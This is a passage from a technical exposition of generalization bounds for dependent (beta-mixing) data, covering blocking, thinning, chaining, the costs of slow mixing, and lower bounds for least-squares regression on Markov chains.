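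For algebraic mixing with β(a) = $\beta_0 a^{-r}$, Mohri and Rostamizadeh assume that $K(x,x)$ is at most $R_0^2$ and bound the trace by $nR_0^2$. The complexity term is then proportional to $\sqrt n/\mu$. They choose μ to minimize the sum of $\sqrt n/\mu$ and μβ(a), up to constants, which gives $\mu = \frac12 n^{(2r+1)/(2r+4)}$ and the bound

$$\Pr\big( yh(x) \le 0 \big) \le \frac1{\rho n} \sum_{t=1}^n \big( \rho - y_t h(x_t) \big)_+ + \frac{8R_0}{\rho}\, n^{\gamma_1} + 3\, n^{\gamma_2} \sqrt{\ln\frac4{\delta'}} ,$$

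$$\gamma_1 = \frac12 \Big( \frac{3}{r+2} - 1 \Big), \qquad \gamma_2 = \frac12 \Big( \frac{3}{2r+4} - 1 \Big), \qquad \delta' = \delta - 2\beta_0\, n^{\gamma_1} .$$

At $r = 4$, the number of blocks is $\mu = \frac12 n^{3/4}$ and the block length is $a = n^{1/4}$. Then $\sqrt n/\mu = 2n^{-1/4}$, which matches $\gamma_1 = -1/4$, and $1/\sqrt{2\mu} = n^{-3/8}$, which matches $\gamma_2 = -3/8$. The mixing term $4\mu\beta_0 a^{-4}$ equals $2\beta_0 n^{-1/4}$, consistent with the formula for δ′. In general, $\gamma_1 = (1-r)/(2r+4)$, which is negative only for $r > 1$. At $r = 1$, neither the complexity term nor the mixing term shrinks as the sample grows.

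This restriction comes from the bound on the trace and not from the dependence. The empirical complexity involves only the μ retained observations, so the calculation above yields a trace over μ diagonal entries, which is at most $\mu R_0^2$. Mohri and Rostamizadeh use all $n$ entries but still divide by μ. The result is valid, since adding nonnegative entries can only increase the trace, but it is too large by a factor of about $\sqrt{n/\mu}$, or $\sqrt{2a}$. With the smaller trace, the complexity term is

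$$\frac{4}{\mu\rho} \sqrt{\mu R_0^2} = \frac{4R_0}{\rho\sqrt\mu} .$$

The Gaussian kernel has $K(x,x) = 1$ for every input, so the trace of its kernel matrix equals the number of points. At $n$ = 10,000 and $r = 4$, the formulas above give μ = 500 and $a$ = 10. The complexity term is 0.8/ρ with the full trace and 0.18/ρ with the trace over the retained points.

The smaller trace also changes the best number of blocks. We now need only that μ tends to infinity while μβ(a) tends to 0, which is possible for every $r > 0$. Balancing $1/\sqrt\mu$ against μβ(a) gives $\mu = \frac12 n^{2r/(2r+3)}$, and the complexity, confidence and mixing terms then all shrink like $n^{-r/(2r+3)}$. If δ stays fixed, the mixing term doesn't need to shrink, so μ can grow like $n^{r/(r+1)}$, as in the previous section, and the margin shrinks like $n^{-r/(2r+2)}$. The table gives the exponent of $n$ in the complexity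 term for each choice.

| r | Trace over all n points | Trace over μ points, balanced | Trace over μ points, fixed δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.100 | −0.125 | −0.167 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.200 | −0.250 |
| 2 | −0.125 | −0.286 | −0.333 |
| 4 | −0.250 | −0.364 | −0.400 |
| 10 | −0.375 | −0.435 | −0.455 |

All three exponents tend to −1/2, the i.i.d. value, as $r$ grows. The balanced exponent also applies, up to logarithms, to Meir's bound on the expected excess risk. Meir states a rate for algebraic mixing only when $r > 1$, but balancing the bound's two terms removes that restriction here too.

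### Transferring i.i.d. inequalities directly

Barrera and Gobet apply thinning to whole classes as well as to single predictors. Suppose that for $m$ independent observations some published theorem bounds the probability of a deviation of $t$ or more, anywhere in the class, by $L(m, t)$. When $a$ divides $n$, the corresponding probability for the dependent sample is at most

$$a\, L\Big( \frac na,\, t \Big) + n\,\beta(a) .$$

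The function $L$ can come from any i.i.d. theorem, without changing its constants. Barrera and Gobet do not require the process to be stationary and allow the functions to change over time. Their version of β compares the distant past with one later observation instead of the whole future, so it is never larger than the usual coefficient and may be smaller. One application is financial risk in rare scenarios, where a Markov chain generates the training data because independent sampling would rarely produce the scenario of interest.

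A direct transfer is especially useful for least-squares regression, where i.i.d. theorems exist that are sharper than the general Rademacher bound. Let $g$ be a predictor's squared loss minus that of the true conditional mean $f_0$. If predictions and targets lie between $-B$ and $B$, the variance of $g$ is at most $16B^2$ times its mean. A predictor close to $f_0$ therefore has an excess loss that barely fluctuates, which McDiarmid's inequality ignores. For a class of VC dimension $V$, and with predictions cut off at $\pm B$, Barrera and Gobet bound the expected squared distance between the fitted predictor and $f_0$ by

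$$C\, \frac{B^2 V \ln n}{\lambda - 1} \cdot \frac an + 16B^2(1+\lambda)\, n\,\beta(a) + \lambda \inf_f \mathbb E\big( f(X) - f_0(X) \big)^2 ,$$

where $C$ is a constant and λ is a number above 1 that we can choose within a bounded range. Under geometric mixing, $a$ can be proportional to $\ln n$, and the first two terms shrink like $1/n$ up to logarithms. Barrera and Gobet contrast this with the rate of about $1/\sqrt n$ that Kuznetsov and Mohri obtain from Rademacher complexity for general losses.

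The drawback is the factor λ in the last term. In the realizable case, when the class contains $f_0$, that term is 0 and the factor has no effect. In the agnostic case, which makes no such assumption, the bound compares the predictor's error with a multiple of the best attainable error, and moving λ towards 1 increases the first term. Meir mentions the same trade-off for time series, where allowing a multiplicative factor removes the square root from the bound.

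As with a single predictor, thinning needs $r > 1$ under algebraic mixing. Balancing $a/n$ against $n a^{-r}$ gives $a = n^{2/(r+1)}$ and an error of order $n^{-(r-1)/(r+1)}$, up to logarithms. At $r = 4$ this is $n^{-0.6}$, compared with $n^{-0.364}$ for the balanced blocked bound. At $r = 1.5$ the blocked bound is better, at $n^{-0.25}$ compared with $n^{-0.2}$ for thinning.

To use the transfer with neural networks, one needs a bound on their covering numbers. Barrera and Gobet quote one for networks with $d$ inputs and one hidden layer of $N$ units, each of which passes a weighted sum of the inputs through an increasing function with values between 0 and 1. If the absolute values of the output weights add up to at most $B$, the logarithm of the covering number at radius $u$ is at most

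$$\big( (2d+5)N + 1 \big) \big( 1 + \ln 12 + \ln(B/u) + \ln(N+1) \big) .$$

With 10 inputs and 20 hidden units, the first factor is 501. The bound holds even when such networks have infinite VC dimension.

### Generic chaining for unbounded data

All the finite-sample bounds above assume bounded losses, which excludes squared error with Gaussian noise. Amorino, Brownlees and Ghosh (2026), in *Concentration Inequalities for Suprema of Empirical Processes with Dependent Data*, drop this assumption. They require the targets and predictions to have tails no heavier than Gaussian, up to constants, and the predictions to change gradually with the inputs. Like Barrera and Gobet, they split the sample into thinned parts and couple each part with independent observations. They only need each observation to be close to its independent copy on average, rather than equal to it with high probability.

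They measure the complexity of the class by generic chaining, a method of Michel Talagrand's. A single cover approximates every function at one fixed radius. Chaining uses a sequence of ever finer approximations and adds up the errors made between one level and the next. Let Θ be the set of parameters that index the predictors. At level $k$, divide Θ into at most $2^{2^k}$ pieces, each level refining the one before, and let $A_k(\theta)$ be the piece that contains θ. Talagrand's functional is

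$$\gamma_2(\Theta) = \inf \sup_{\theta \in \Theta} \sum_{k \ge 0} 2^{k/2}\, \mathrm{diam}\, A_k(\theta) ,$$

where the infimum is over all such sequences of divisions. The weight $2^{k/2}$ is, up to a constant, the square root of the logarithm of the number of pieces, which is what it costs to control all of them at once. The related functional $\gamma_1$ has weights $2^k$ and accounts for the heavier tails of squared errors.

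For β(k) ≤ $k^{-r}$ with $r > 4$, let $\nu = n^{(r-4)/(r+2)}$, rounded up. Amorino and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - 13/\nu$, the predictor $\hat f$ with the smallest empirical risk satisfies

$$R(\hat f) \le \inf_{f \in \mathcal F} R(f) + C \Big( \gamma_2(\Theta) \sqrt{\frac{\ln \nu}{\nu}} + \gamma_1(\Theta) \frac{\ln\nu}{\nu} + \frac{1}{\sqrt\nu} \Big) .$$

This is the classical i.i.d. rate with ν in place of $n$. Amorino and colleagues call ν the effective sample size, but it is the approximate size of each thinned part, which the analyst chooses, not the number of independent observations that would give the same accuracy. For a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed size and $d$ inputs, the excess risk is of order $\sqrt{d \ln\nu/\nu}$ when ν is large compared with $d$. The guarantee covers the exact minimizer of the empirical risk, which the gradient-based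 training used in practice may not find.

Unbounded data require much faster mixing. At $r = 10$, ν is only $\sqrt n$, or 1,000 for a million observations. For bounded losses and a fixed δ, the number of blocks at the same $r$ grows like $n^{10/11}$, which is about 285,000 before constants. The threshold $r > 4$ is consistent with a coupling error proportional to $n\,\beta(a)^{1/4}$, which can vanish for spacings $a$ below $n$ only if β falls faster than $k^{-4}$. The fractional power arises because a rare coupling failure can cause an arbitrarily large error when the loss is unbounded, so the coupling error depends on both the probability of failure and the size of the tails.

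A different refinement takes into account how close a predictor is to the best one. *Trade-off Between Dependence and Complexity for Nonparametric Learning* (2024) bounds deviations only over functions within a given distance of a target, under β-mixing and a related condition based on correlations. Like the least-squares argument, these localized bounds use the fact that fluctuations are small near the target. They give faster rates for several problems, including classification under the Mammen–Tsybakov margin condition, which limits how often the two labels are almost equally likely.

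## Why the bounds become vacuous when mixing is slow

Slow mixing forces the blocks to be long, so even a large sample may contain very few of them. Both terms that the Rademacher bound adds to the empirical risk shrink only as the number of blocks μ grows. The simpler one is the confidence term,

$$M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta')}{2\mu}}, \qquad \delta' = \delta - 2(\mu-1)\,\beta(a),$$

which remains even when the class contains a single predictor. Take $M = 1$, δ = 0.05, $n$ = 100,000 and the symmetric two-state chain, for which β(k) = ½λ^k. The table gives the confidence term for three values of λ. It also gives the correlation-based effective sample size of the constant predictor's loss, $n(1-\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$, and the confidence term for that many independent observations.

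| λ | Block length a | Blocks μ | Confidence term | Effective sample size | Term for that many independent observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 500 | 0.063 | 5,263 | 0.017 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 50 | 0.193 | 503 | 0.055 |
| 0.999 | 10,000 | 5 | 0.608 | 50 | 0.173 |

For 100,000 independent observations the term is 0.0039. Most of the increase comes from the dependence in the data, since a sample worth 50 independent observations cannot give a precise estimate. But the confidence term is about 3.5 times as large as the effective sample size would justify. In 2004, León and Perron proved a version of Hoeffding's inequality for reversible Markov chains that replaces $n$ with $n(1-\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$ when λ is positive. So the last column is a valid bound for this chain and one fixed predictor.

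At λ = 0.9999, the block argument gives no useful bound. With two blocks in each half, each block has length 25,000 and the mixing term is 0.082, which is more than δ. With one block in each half, the mixing term vanishes, but the confidence term is 1.36, which makes the bound vacuous because the loss never exceeds 1.

With a whole class of predictors, the bound becomes vacuous much sooner. A linear classifier with $d$ inputs and an intercept can label any $d+1$ points in general position in every possible way. If the inputs have a density, the complexity term $2\,\mathfrak R_\mu$ therefore equals 1 once $d$ reaches $\mu - 1$. This happens at 499 inputs with 500 blocks, 49 with 50 blocks and 4 with 5 blocks, compared with 99,999 inputs for 100,000 independent observations.

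### The best block length

Shortening the blocks gives more of them but increases β(a). At λ = 0.9, blocks of 88 observations give no guarantee at δ = 0.05, because the mixing term is 0.053, which exceeds δ. The confidence term is 0.077 for blocks of 89 and falls to its minimum of 0.063 at a length of about 100. Making the blocks somewhat longer than that increases the term only slightly, to 0.067 at a length of 120.

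At λ = 0.99, the best block length is about 820, which leaves 61 blocks and reduces the term from 0.193 to 0.183. At λ = 0.999, it is 6,250, which leaves 8 blocks and reduces the term from 0.61 to 0.50. In all three cases, the best block length allocates between a quarter and a third of δ to the mixing term.

Metakalard and colleagues recommend the shortest blocks that keep δ′ positive. This can be a poor choice for a single predictor, as the jump from 0.063 to 0.077 shows. It works better for a large finite class, because ln(1/δ′) is only a small part of the logarithm in the bound. Their example is a Gaussian autoregression with coefficient 0.5 and $n$ = 200,000. They store its single parameter in 32 bits, so the class has at most $2^{32}$ members. At δ = 0.05 the shortest permitted block length is 17, which agrees with the approximation β(k) ≈ $0.5^k/\pi$ for this process.

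Clipping the data and the predictions at ±3 limits the squared loss to at most 36. With blocks of 17, the bound on the risk is 4.36, although the empirical risk is 0.98. With blocks of 40, the bound is 6.09. Always predicting 0 has a risk of only about 1.31, so neither bound shows that the fitted model is better than that. Both bounds are still far below 36, so they are not vacuous in the strict sense.

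Part of the problem is a loose constant. The finite-class inequality from the previous section gives a margin half as large and a bound of about 2.7. A second theorem in the same paper, which uses thinned data and a variance-dependent inequality, gives 1.69. With 200,000 independent observations, Hoeffding's inequality would give 1.27, just enough to show an improvement over predicting 0.

### Geometric mixing costs a mixing time and a logarithm

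For the two-state chain with λ near 1, the effective sample size is about $n(1-\lambda)/2$ and the number of blocks is $n/(2a)$, so the effective sample size is about $a(1-\lambda)$ times the number of blocks. This factor is also the block length $a$ in units of $1/(1-\lambda)$, which is proportional to the mixing time. At the best block lengths, the factor is about 10 for λ = 0.9, 8 for λ = 0.99 and 6 for λ = 0.999.

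Blocks of one mixing time, which is 7 steps at λ = 0.9, would give a mixing term of about 3,400 because each half has more than 7,000 blocks. *Margin Certificates for Voting Classifiers under Mixing Dependence* (2026) warns against this block length for the same reason. *Geometric Dictionary Learning of Dynamical Systems with Optimal Transport* (2026) uses the logarithmic block length derived earlier and obtains a number of blocks of order $n/\ln(n/\delta)$, which is nearly the i.i.d. rate when the mixing speed is fixed.

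Under geometric mixing, the required sample size exceeds that for independent data only by the mixing time times a logarithmic factor. To bring the confidence term down to 0.1 with half of δ reserved for mixing, the two-state chain requires about 38,000 observations at λ = 0.9, 398,000 at λ = 0.99 and 4.0 million at λ = 0.999. With independent data, 150 are enough. Each tenfold increase in the mixing time multiplies the required sample size by about ten.

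Multiplying the required sample size by the mixing time can still require more data than is available. It also makes the required sample size sensitive to errors in the mixing time, which is hard to determine, as Maurer (2023) points out in *Generalization for slowly mixing processes*. Doubling the estimated mixing time doubles the required sample. Maurer proves a bound in which the mixing time appears only as an added term, but it uses the largest training loss instead of the average and works only for data close to a low-dimensional set.

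The predictor's memory adds to the required spacing between examples, as in Meir's theorem. Gahtan and Bronstein (2025), in *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks*, consider an autoregression with correlation 0.8 and about 18,000 observations, where the effective sample size based on correlation is 2,000. Each training example contains a window of 32 past values, and they keep one example from every 78, which leaves 230. If they ignored the window, they would keep about 390.

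The logarithm comes from the proof. For a fixed bounded statistic on a reversible chain, *Margin Certificates* removes it with the same kind of spectral inequality as León and Perron's. A Bernstein inequality also tightens the bound. At λ = 0.9, the constant predictor's average loss over a block of 100 has variance 0.043, whereas Hoeffding's inequality allows for 0.25. With the true variance, Bernstein's inequality reduces the confidence term from 0.063 to 0.029. At λ = 0.999, with 8 blocks, it reduces the term only from 0.50 to 0.43, because the range of the block averages matters more when there are few blocks.

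If the correlations are unknown, β can bound the variance, as in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025). The effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations the sample counts as in a bound, then depends on the size of the deviation. *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling* (2026) distinguishes several effective sample sizes for the same data, including one that varies with the deviation and one based on the long-run variance.

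For Markov chains with a known transition matrix, all these quantities can be made explicit. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) bounds β(k) by a constant times $|\lambda_2|^k$, where $\lambda_2$ is the matrix's eigenvalue other than 1, and keeps every constant in the final bound. For the symmetric two-state chain, $\lambda_2$ is λ.

### The floor on δ

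For a given block length, the Rademacher bound requires δ to exceed $2(\mu-1)\beta(a)$. With independent data, δ can be arbitrarily small, and the margin grows only like $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}$.

Longer blocks lower the floor. Under geometric mixing, each tenfold reduction requires a fixed number of extra steps per block, about 22 for the two-state chain at λ = 0.9. But how fast the floor falls as the sample grows depends on the constant in the block length. Gahtan and Bronstein choose a spacing of about $(\ln n)/c$ when β(k) ≤ $Ce^{-ck}$, which makes the mixing term of order $1/\ln n$, so their floor falls very slowly. Doubling the spacing would reduce the mixing term to order $1/(n \ln n)$ and keep half as many examples.

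Under algebraic mixing, raising the confidence level requires much more data. Suppose β(a) = 1/a and we want a confidence term of 0.1, reserving half of δ for mixing. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the required sample from 7.7 million to 179 million observations, a factor of 23. For independent data, the same change raises it from 150 to 265.

The floor can also be hard to see when a bound is stated as a rate of convergence. In Mohri and Rostamizadeh's kernel bound for algebraic mixing, the mixing term at $r = 4$ is $2\beta_0 n^{-1/4}$, and δ must exceed it. With $\beta_0 = 1$ and δ = 0.05, the bound therefore gives no guarantee until $n$ exceeds 2.56 million. At $r = 2$ the threshold is about 6.6 × 10^12. These thresholds result from choosing the number of blocks so that several terms shrink at the same rate. If we instead choose the number of blocks for a fixed δ of 0.05, the underlying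 theorem at $r = 4$ needs about 114,000 observations to bring its confidence term to 0.1.

Some floor is unavoidable because all $n$ observations can be copies of a single draw. In the process where each observation repeats the previous one with probability $q$ and is otherwise a fresh draw, this happens with probability $q^{n-1}$, which is $\beta(n-1)$. But $\beta(n-1)$ is usually far smaller than $2(\mu-1)\beta(a)$, so most of the floor comes from the proof.

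The factor $\mu - 1$ appears because the proof requires the real blocks to match the independent ones in every position. Berbee's coupling can tolerate a few mismatches, as shown earlier for a single average. The mismatched blocks are the same for every function, so the largest change in any average over the class is also at most $M\beta(a)$ in expectation. By Markov's inequality, for any η > 0, the following bound holds for every $f$ in the class with probability at least $1-\delta$:

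$$R(f) \le \hat R_n(f) + 2\,\mathfrak R_\mu(\mathcal F) + M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta')}{2\mu}} + M\eta, \qquad \delta' = \delta - \frac{\beta(a)}{\eta} .$$

Now δ must exceed β(a)/η, which does not grow with the number of blocks, but the bound includes an extra margin $M\eta$. For the copied coin, β(a) = 1/2, so at δ = 0.05 the extra margin would have to exceed $10M$, and the bound is still vacuous, as it should be.

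### Algebraic mixing and growth in 1/r

Now fix the accuracy at 0.1 and let β(a) = $a^{-r}$, again with $M = 1$ and δ = 0.05. Give half of δ to the mixing term, so that δ′ = 0.025. The confidence term is at most 0.1 when

$$\mu \ge \frac{\ln(2/0.025)}{2 \times 0.1^2} \approx 219.1,$$

which means 220 blocks. The mixing term is at most 0.025 when $a \ge (4(\mu-1)/\delta)^{1/r}$, so

$$n = 2a\mu \ge 2\mu \Big( \frac{4(\mu-1)}{\delta} \Big)^{1/r} = 440 \times 17{,}520^{1/r} .$$

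The number of blocks needed does not depend on $r$, but the length of each block grows exponentially in $1/r$. The table compares these sample sizes with those from two other bounds. The first is the bound that allows mismatched blocks, with 0.05 of the margin for mismatches and 0.05 for the confidence term. The second applies Chebyshev's inequality to one predictor fixed in advance and bounds the covariance of its losses $k$ steps apart by β(k).

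| r | Block length a | n, Rademacher bound | n, with mismatches allowed | n, Chebyshev for one predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 5,280 | 10,500 | 4,800 |
| 2 | 133 | 58,500 | 50,900 | 7,100 |
| 1 | 17,520 | 7.7 million | 1.4 million | 41,000 |
| 1/2 | 3.1 × 10^8 | 1.35 × 10^11 | 1.1 × 10^9 | 2.8 × 10^7 |
| 1/4 | 9.4 × 10^16 | 4.1 × 10^19 | 7.2 × 10^14 | 8.6 × 10^13 |

Dividing δ optimally instead of equally reduces the Rademacher figure by only about 11% at $r = 1$ and 31% at $r = 1/2$. Keeping only every $a$-th observation helps more, for the reason given earlier for a single predictor. The number of observations required is then 1.4 million at $r = 1$ and 1.0 × 10^10 at $r = 1/2$, but it still grows exponentially in $1/r$, with 7,360 in place of 17,520.

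Chebyshev's inequality shows how much of this growth the data could be responsible for. When $r$ is above 1, the variance of the empirical risk is of order $1/n$, as for independent data. The steep growth between $r = 2$ and $r = 1$ in the Rademacher column therefore comes mostly from the proof. When $r$ is below 1 and the losses really have correlations of order $k^{-r}$, the variance of the empirical risk is of order $n^{-r}$. Reaching a standard deviation of ε then takes a sample of order $\varepsilon^{-2/r}$, which is exponential in $1/r$ whatever inequality we use. Even so, at $r = 1/2$ the Rademacher figure is nearly 5,000 times the Chebyshev figure. (The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Chebyshev's inequality covers only one predictor.)

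For any fixed $r$, the required sample size $n$ is still polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$. Since $\mu$ is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, $n$ is of order $\varepsilon^{-2(1+1/r)}$. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies $n$ by about 16 at $r = 1$ and 64 at $r = 1/2$, compared with 4 for independent data.

If β(k) falls only like $1/\ln k$, even this is lost. The condition on the mixing term becomes

$$a \ge \exp\Big( \frac{4(\mu-1)}{\delta} \Big),$$

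so the block length is exponential in the number of blocks. With 220 blocks it is $e^{17,520}$, a number with more than 7,600 digits. If we allow mismatches, the exponent is 800 and no longer depends on μ, but $e^{800}$ still has 348 digits. And if the correlations of the losses also fall like $1/\ln k$, the variance of the empirical risk falls only like $1/\ln n$, so the sample must grow exponentially in $1/\varepsilon^2$ for any method of proof that uses the empirical risk.

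### Exponential growth in other quantities

Simchowitz, Mania and colleagues (2018) write in *Learning Without Mixing* that early finite-sample results on identifying linear systems often contain quantities that are exponential in the system's degree, or order, which is roughly the number of past values or internal states that determine its next output. They cite Campi and Weyer (2002) and Vidyasagar and Karandikar (2008) as examples.

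Exponential growth in the order is not a general feature of learning-theory bounds for linear systems. *A Learning Theory Approach to System Identification*, a 2002 conference paper by Vidyasagar and Karandikar, bounds the pseudo-dimension of a class of autoregressive models. The bound is linear in the number of parameters and in the length of the input sequence, and logarithmic in the degree of the polynomials involved. The 2008 article that followed, *A learning theory approach to system identification and stochastic adaptive control*, combines such results with fading memory, where the effect of distant inputs becomes negligible, and also shows that a large class of stable nonlinear systems produces β-mixing series. *Finite sample properties of linear model identification*, published in 1999, shows that the required number of data points grows at most quadratically with the number of parameters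 for two standard types of linear model.

Large constants in the mixing rate need not make the bound vacuous. The powers of a $d \times d$ matrix can grow considerably before they decay, and general bounds on them contain factors such as $K^d$ for some constant $K$. If $\beta(k) \le Ce^{-ck}$ and $C$ contains such a factor, the block length depends on $C$ only through $\ln C$, which grows linearly in $d$. Under algebraic mixing, where $\beta(k) \le Ck^{-r}$, the block length is proportional to $C^{1/r}$, so it still grows exponentially in $d$.

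*Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn* (Tsiamis and Pappas, 2021) shows that for certain classes of linear systems, any algorithm needs a sample size exponential in the dimension to recover the matrix that governs the system. This happens because noise or control inputs drive only some of the states directly and reach the others through weak links, so the data contain little information about part of the matrix. Slow mixing is not the cause, and a model can predict well without recovering the matrix.

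The mixing time can grow exponentially with a physical quantity, such as the height of an energy barrier. A particle that moves randomly between two valleys crosses the barrier between them at a rate of about $e^{-h}$ per step, where $h$ is the height of the barrier relative to the temperature. If we record only which valley the particle is in, we get approximately a two-state chain that switches with probability $e^{-h}$ at each step, and its mixing time is about $0.35\,e^h$ steps. Reducing the confidence term to 0.1 then requires about $2{,}000\,e^h$ observations, which is 44 million at $h = 10$ and nearly $10^{12}$ at $h = 20$.

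In a magnet where every spin interacts with every other, the barrier between "mostly up" and "mostly down" at low temperature is proportional to the number of spins, so the mixing time grows exponentially with the dimension. High dimension alone does not make mixing slow. A walk that replaces a randomly chosen one of $d$ binary coordinates with a fresh coin toss at each step mixes in about $\frac12 d \ln d$ steps. When there is a real barrier, the data themselves limit what can be learned, because a sample that never crosses it contains no information about the other side.

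**Network depth.** Deep networks introduce exponential factors through the complexity term. Gahtan and Bronstein bound the complexity of temporal convolutional networks, which apply the same filters at every time step, by a quantity proportional to

$$\frac{R\,\sqrt{D \ln(2p)}}{\sqrt B},$$

where $D$ is the number of layers, $p$ the width of the filters in time steps and $B$ the number of retained examples. They emphasize the factor $\sqrt D$, which replaces a factor exponential in depth. But $R$ is the product of the norm limits of all the layers. If each limit is 2, then $R = 2^D$, which is 256 for eight layers, while $\sqrt D$ is only 2.8. Their norm adds up the norms of all the filters in a layer, so the limit can be much larger than 2. With 32 filters of norm 1/2 it is 16, and $R$ for eight layers is about 4.3 billion.

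In the experiments, the bounds are orders of magnitude larger than the measured differences between test and training error. Dependence explains only a small part of this discrepancy. Replacing 18,000 observations with 230 retained examples increases the complexity term by a factor of about 9, while the product of norms would be just as large for independent data.

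## When dependence must cost data

A blocked bound treats $n$ observations as $n/(2a)$ independent ones, and for some processes a reduction of this size is unavoidable. Suppose a process repeats each fresh draw $m$ times. A sample of $n$ observations then contains only $n/m$ distinct draws, and the copies add no information, so no method can learn more from it than from $n/m$ independent observations. Ziemann and colleagues identify this process as the worst case behind the loss of sample size in blocked bounds.

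If the sample starts with a fresh draw, observations at least $m$ steps apart are independent, so β(k) = 0 from $k = m$ onwards. Blocks of length $m$ then lose only the factor of 2 that comes from splitting the sample into halves. (This process is not strictly stationary, because its joint distributions depend on the position within a run. Starting at a random position makes it stationary, but with continuous draws β(k) then never falls below $1 - 1/m$, as for a periodic chain.)

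Runs of random length avoid this complication. The earlier process, which repeats its last value with probability $q$ and otherwise makes a fresh draw, is stationary with β(k) = $q^k$. At $q = 0.99$, a sample of 10,000 contains about 100 distinct draws. The ordinary average has an effective sample size of about 50 because it gives long runs more weight. Counting each distinct draw once raises the effective sample size to about 100.

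In *Self-normalized Bernstein Inequalities for Regenerative Processes and Applications to Learning Without Independence*, Banerjee and Alquier (2026) use the repeated-observation process to prove a lower bound. They study regenerative processes, which restart at random times and whose cycles, the stretches between restarts, are independent and identically distributed. In their example, every cycle has length $m$ and repeats one random label, which is 1 with probability either $\frac12 - h$ or $\frac12 + h$. With $h = \frac{1}{16}\sqrt{m/n}$, the $n/m$ independent labels are too few to distinguish the two cases reliably. Any estimator of the risk therefore errs by at least $h$ with probability at least 3/8 in at least one of the two cases.

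The average loss over completed cycles has error of the same order, $\sqrt{m/n}$, whenever the cycle lengths have mean $m$ and a suitably bounded moment of some order above 2. But the constants in the upper and lower bounds differ greatly. At δ = 0.05, the upper bound is at least 1,100 times $\sqrt{m/n}$, so it is vacuous for losses between 0 and 1 until $n$ exceeds about 1.26 million times $m$.

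### Least squares on Markov chains

Repeating observations is an artificial form of dependence, but linear regression on a Markov chain can lose as much information to dependence. *Least Squares Regression with Markovian Data* (Bresler, Nagaraj and colleagues, 2020) studies inputs $X_t$ from a stationary, finite-state chain in $d$ dimensions with mixing time $t_{\text{mix}}$. Each target $Y_t$ depends on $X_t$ and on fresh randomness. Let $w^*$ be the weight vector of the best linear predictor, and let σ² be that predictor's risk. The excess risk of a fitted predictor is its risk minus σ².

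In the agnostic case, the error $Y_t - \langle w^*, X_t \rangle$ may depend on the input. For every algorithm, there is then a chain with mixing time at most $t_{\text{mix}}$ on which the expected excess risk is at least a constant times

$$\frac{t_{\text{mix}}\,\sigma^2 d}{n} ,$$

provided that $n$ is at least of order $d^2\, t_{\text{mix}}\,\sigma^2$. Independent data would give $\sigma^2 d/n$.

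Discarding most of the data nearly attains this limit. Bresler and colleagues keep one observation in every $t_{\text{mix}} \cdot 5\log_2 n$ and run stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on those, adjusting the weights a little after each example. The resulting excess risk exceeds the lower bound by a factor of order $\ln n$, which is large in practice. With a mixing time of 35 steps and $n$ = 100,000, the method keeps one observation in every 2,940, or 34 in total.

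### Two chains with the same data

The proof of the lower bound is easiest to follow in one dimension. Suppose the input is +1 or −1 and the target is always 1. A linear predictor $wx$ has loss $(w-1)^2$ at +1 and $(w+1)^2$ at −1, so the best $w$ is the fraction of time the chain spends at +1 minus the fraction it spends at −1. Fitting the regression therefore means estimating how often the chain visits each state.

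Now take two chains. The first leaves either state with probability $p$ per step, so its optimum is 0. The second leaves −1 with probability $p$ but leaves +1 with probability $p + h$, so its optimum is $-h/(2p+h)$. Only the roughly $n/2$ steps that start at +1 provide evidence about $h$, and each is a coin toss with a small chance of leaving. If $h$ is smaller than about $\sqrt{p/n}$, we can construct the two chains together so that they produce identical data with probability at least 1/2.

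An algorithm that receives identical data returns the same $w$ for both chains, so for at least one chain it misses the optimum by at least half the distance between the two optima. With $h$ of order $\sqrt{p/n}$, that distance is of order $1/\sqrt{pn}$. The excess risk is the squared distance from the optimum, so it is at least of order $1/(pn)$. Because the mixing time is proportional to $1/p$, this is the order of the mixing time divided by $n$. For $d$ dimensions, Bresler and colleagues use $d$ such pairs of inputs. The chain visits each pair only $1/d$ of the time, which adds the factor $d$ to the bound.

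For example, let $p = 0.01$ and $n$ = 10,000. The first chain leaves +1 about 50 times, give or take 7, which is too few to distinguish a leaving probability of 0.010 from one of 0.012. Yet the optima for these two probabilities are 0 and −0.091. Least squares returns the average of the inputs. On the first chain, their effective sample size is about 101, so the expected excess risk is about 0.0099, compared with 0.0001 for independent inputs.

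### Independent noise

The lower bound no longer applies if the linear model is correct and the noise is independent of the inputs. Suppose $Y_t = w^* X_t + \xi_t$ in the same example, where the $\xi_t$ are independent with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The error of the least-squares fit is the average of $X_t \xi_t$, which has variance $\sigma^2/n$ for any sequence of $\pm 1$ inputs. The optimum does not depend on how often the chain visits each state, so uncertainty about those frequencies does not increase the error.

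Bresler and colleagues prove that the rate $\sigma^2 d/n$ is attainable for every finite-state chain in their setting. Their algorithm runs many copies of SGD in parallel and assigns them observations in turn, so each copy receives widely spaced observations and together they use all the data. Averaging the copies removes the mixing time from the noise term. Ordinary SGD with a fixed step size can still lose a factor of $t_{\text{mix}}$, but that loss is due to the algorithm.

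Slow mixing still increases error when the sample is small, because a learner needs to see the relevant inputs at least once. The earlier chain enters a rare state with probability 0.0001 per step and spends 1% of its time there. A sample of 10,000 steps from this chain misses the state with probability 0.36, whereas an independent sample of the same size would almost never miss it. If only the rare state provides information about one weight, a sample that misses it can't determine that weight, even without noise. The resulting error decays exponentially once $n$ exceeds the mixing time multiplied by a factor that reflects how rare the input is.

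### Experience replay

Some of the loss can also be recovered on chains with more structure. Bresler and colleagues analyse a Gaussian autoregression in $d$ dimensions,

$$X_{t+1} = \sqrt{1-s^2}\, X_t + s\, G_{t+1} ,$$

where the $G_t$ are independent Gaussian vectors, and the targets have independent noise. Its mixing time is of order $(\ln d)/s^2$. When $s$ is small, consecutive inputs are nearly parallel, so successive SGD updates correct almost the same direction. The expected error then shrinks by a factor of at most about $s^2/d$ per step.

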